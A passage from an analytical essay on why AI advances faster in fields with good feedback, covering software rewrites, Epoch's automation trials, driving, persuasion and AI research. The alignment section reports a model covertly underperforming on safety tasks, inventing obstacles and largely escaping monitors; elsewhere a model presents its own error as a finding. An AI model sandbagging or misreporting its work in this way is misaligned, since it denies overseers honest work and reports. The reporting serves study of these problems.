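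These rewrites were long tasks, which the earlier sections suggest should be difficult, but a rewrite can be checked unusually well because the old program already shows what the new one should do. Engineers can give both programs the same input and compare the results piece by piece, so they get feedback long before the whole job is finished. A new product has no old version to compare it with, and it may pass every test and still be something nobody wants.

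### Research tasks and writing

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested models on its own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models in the October round met 65% of the criteria the group would apply to an employee, but every output would still have needed revision or been rejected. The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that involved judgment.

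In a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set the models' text length limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The code had run and no automatic test would have caught the mistake, so recognising it required someone to ask whether the result made sense.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported in November that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two were nearly tied on Epoch's index of benchmark scores, so a general benchmark score was a poor proxy for this work. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a serious fault if a model has to judge its own progress as it learns.

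"None" slightly exaggerates the gap, because Epoch removes tasks that AI has mastered, leaving only those it still fails. Before the October results, Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task that Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do on the first attempt, and it now partly automates that step.

Fiction should be harder still, since readers don't agree on what is good. The blind comparisons by Chakrabarty and colleagues only partly support this, because expert readers came to prefer the AI's passages once the models had trained on each author's complete works. The models improved by imitation, which requires many good examples but no feedback on trials, so they didn't need a verifier of good prose. The passages were also short and in the style of an existing author. Imitation helps less with a new style, or with a plot that has to stay coherent over 300 pages.

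### Driving and persuasion

Driving fits the speed-limit argument well. Waymo's cars have a low crash rate on city streets, where they now give more than half a million rides a week, but reaching that point took many years of driving on real roads. California's freeway restriction of November 2026 followed a rare situation at a construction closure, where Sataua reports that one of the cars tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Even a very large fleet collects few examples of such events.

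The restriction also shows that a bad enough failure can end the trials altogether, which the earlier formula for affordable trials leaves out. Waymo responded by pausing driverless freeway rides nationwide, so for now its cars can't learn from freeway driving without a person on board. Narayanan and Kapoor write that the robotaxi company Cruise expanded more aggressively than Waymo, and that losing its licence was a large part of why it fell behind. A learner that could lose permission to continue has to be more cautious than the average cost of a mistake would suggest.

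Persuasion looks at first like an exception, because AI does it well even though it is a social skill with no agreed standard of excellence, like writing. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

AI's progress at persuading people to donate is less surprising given the properties of the task. Whether someone donated can be verified without the disputes that arise over whether an essay is good. The result is known within minutes of the conversation starting, and a company can run thousands of conversations at once. The feedback is noisy because people differ a great deal, but trials are cheap enough to run many and average out the noise. However, the result only verifies that someone's behavior changed, so a misleading argument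 would score as highly as an honest one if both led to a donation.

Good feedback on persuasion was available, but that doesn't prove the models learned from it. They were also pretrained on an enormous number of arguments, and ordinary training on people's ratings may reward a convincing manner. Either would explain the result even if the models were never trained to raise donations.

*AI as Normal Technology* predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interest. Narayanan and Kapoor thought that luck limited performance on both tasks and that people were already close to the limit. The threefold advantage in donations suggests that canvassers were far from any such limit. It doesn't refute the prediction itself, because many people are happy to give to charity. The essay had already raised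 that objection to an earlier test, in which people could give up a £20 bonus.

### AI research

AI research should be an easy case for AI in some respects. AI companies study their own product on their own computers, so they don't need another organisation to share its data, and a failed experiment usually harms nobody. Cotra worries that they might concentrate on speeding up their own research and turn to ordinary products only afterwards.

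The evidence so far is mixed. Google DeepMind reported in October that it had seen no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. In November the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. By this he meant AI systems helping scientists design, train and debug the next ones, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

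Feedback differs widely across the parts of research. Running code gives a result in seconds, a large training run can take months, and nobody can check at the outset whether a research question is worth asking. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, with four spent writing code and six spent running experiments and interpreting them. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast, the project takes 6.4 weeks, a speed-up of 56%. Even if the coding took no time, the project would still take six weeks. AI can therefore write nearly all of a laboratory's code while speeding up its research much less than it speeds up the coding.

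The two statements from Google DeepMind may also both be true. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, AI might be an important reason why progress has stayed steady instead of slowing. Computing power, investment and AI assistance have grown together, so their effects are hard to separate, which is a credit assignment problem. The October report attributed the above-trend score of one model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing and investment. An interview is weaker evidence than a measured trend, but a trend alone can't show how fast progress would have been without AI.

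A randomised trial could measure how much AI tools raise engineers' productivity. Cotra proposed that AI companies disclose their internal experiments on this, along with records of how much authority they give AI systems. Narayanan replied that signs of rapid, broad deference to AI would substantially change his views, though even then he expects the effects outside the companies to be gradual. In remarks quoted by O'Reilly, he says recursive self-improvement would be no exception to the usual slow spread of technology.

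### Alignment research

Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, uses much of the same code and computing as other AI research, but its results are harder to check. A company can measure whether a new method makes a model better at mathematics, but a model that behaves well in every test may behave differently in a situation nobody tested.

*Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a further difficulty, which is that a model can covertly do worse work when a task is described as safety research. OpenAI staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles during safety research. The company then gave the model matched coding tasks, described either as safety research or as capabilities research. The model completed about 10% of the graded items under the safety description and 16% under the capabilities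 description, and did not disclose that it was doing worse work. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

A score of 10% on a hard task looks the same whether the model tried and failed or didn't try. OpenAI could detect the difference only because it compared tasks that required the same work but were described differently. This is the paired design from the section on noise, used here to expose a bias. Most real research has no matched task, so nobody knows what score an honest attempt would have achieved.

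Verifiability as defined so far doesn't fully cover this problem. A proof checker can confirm that a proof is correct, but if a model returns no proof, the checker can't show whether the model looked for one. The same underperformance could occur in mathematics, but it would do less damage there because any proof the model did return would still be sound, whereas a cursory search for a safety flaw can end in a falsely reassuring report.

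Poor verifiability explains why the behaviour was hard to notice, and perhaps why training didn't remove it, but not why the model did worse. The drop in performance was associated with ethical doubts about the tasks, and OpenAI says an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of them, such as teaching models to evade monitors. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

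### Rival explanations

The domains where AI has done best differ from the others in more than feedback, and at least four other explanations compete with it.

The amount of training data matters, as the fiction experiment shows, but it explains less about the order in which fields advanced. The internet holds far more ordinary prose than research mathematics, yet models solve open mathematical problems and still struggle to choose the main finding of a short report.

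Laboratories' priorities explain some differences between models. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 on Epoch's mathematics index but 164 on its software index, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. Both fields have good automatic checks, so feedback can't easily explain why different companies lead in each. Feedback better explains why several companies' models share a weakness in open-ended work.

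Commercial demand could explain AI's progress in software but not in pure mathematics, since Leech and colleagues see no practical use for the 199-page proof. Drug companies would pay a great deal for a reliable way to predict which molecules will succeed in phase 3, but AI has not provided one. Demand may also influence what researchers measure. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) chose 11 domains where they expect AI to matter most, including chip design and trading, and deliberately left out government and real estate. If other researchers choose domains the same way, progress in less lucrative fields could go unnoticed.

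Transfer, in which training in one field improves performance in another, is the hardest rival explanation to rule out because it also predicts that checkable fields will lead. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best models went from struggling at the strategy video game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its base difficulty within six months. The game gives clear feedback, but AI companies may never have trained their models on it, so the improvement may have come from training in other fields. GPT-6's protein designs may be another case of transfer, since it is a general-purpose model.

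Two interventions would help to separate the explanations.

| Main cause of progress | A field gets a reliable check, but no extra data or money | Laboratories spend much more on a field without one |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the field itself | Progress speeds up | Little change |
| Training data | Little change | Progress speeds up if the money buys good examples |
| Priorities or demand | Little change | Progress speeds up |
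| Transfer from other fields | Little change | Little change |

Mathematics offers something close to the first intervention, because mathematicians have translated the foundations of some fields into Lean much more fully than those of others. If automatic checking drives progress, models should solve a larger share of open problems in the well-covered fields than in fields with a similar amount of published work but little formal mathematics. If skill transfers easily, the difference should be small. The 4,000 problems that OpenAI posed would suit this test if the company released its failures as well as its successes.

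The table can't distinguish transfer from a general increase in model size, which would raise performance everywhere. To separate the two, a laboratory would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with extra practice on checkable tasks, and compare them on work neither had practised, such as drafting a legal complaint after interviewing a client. Cotra's objection that only the companies know what their models trained on still applies, so outsiders would need access to the training records to be sure the legal work was new to the models.
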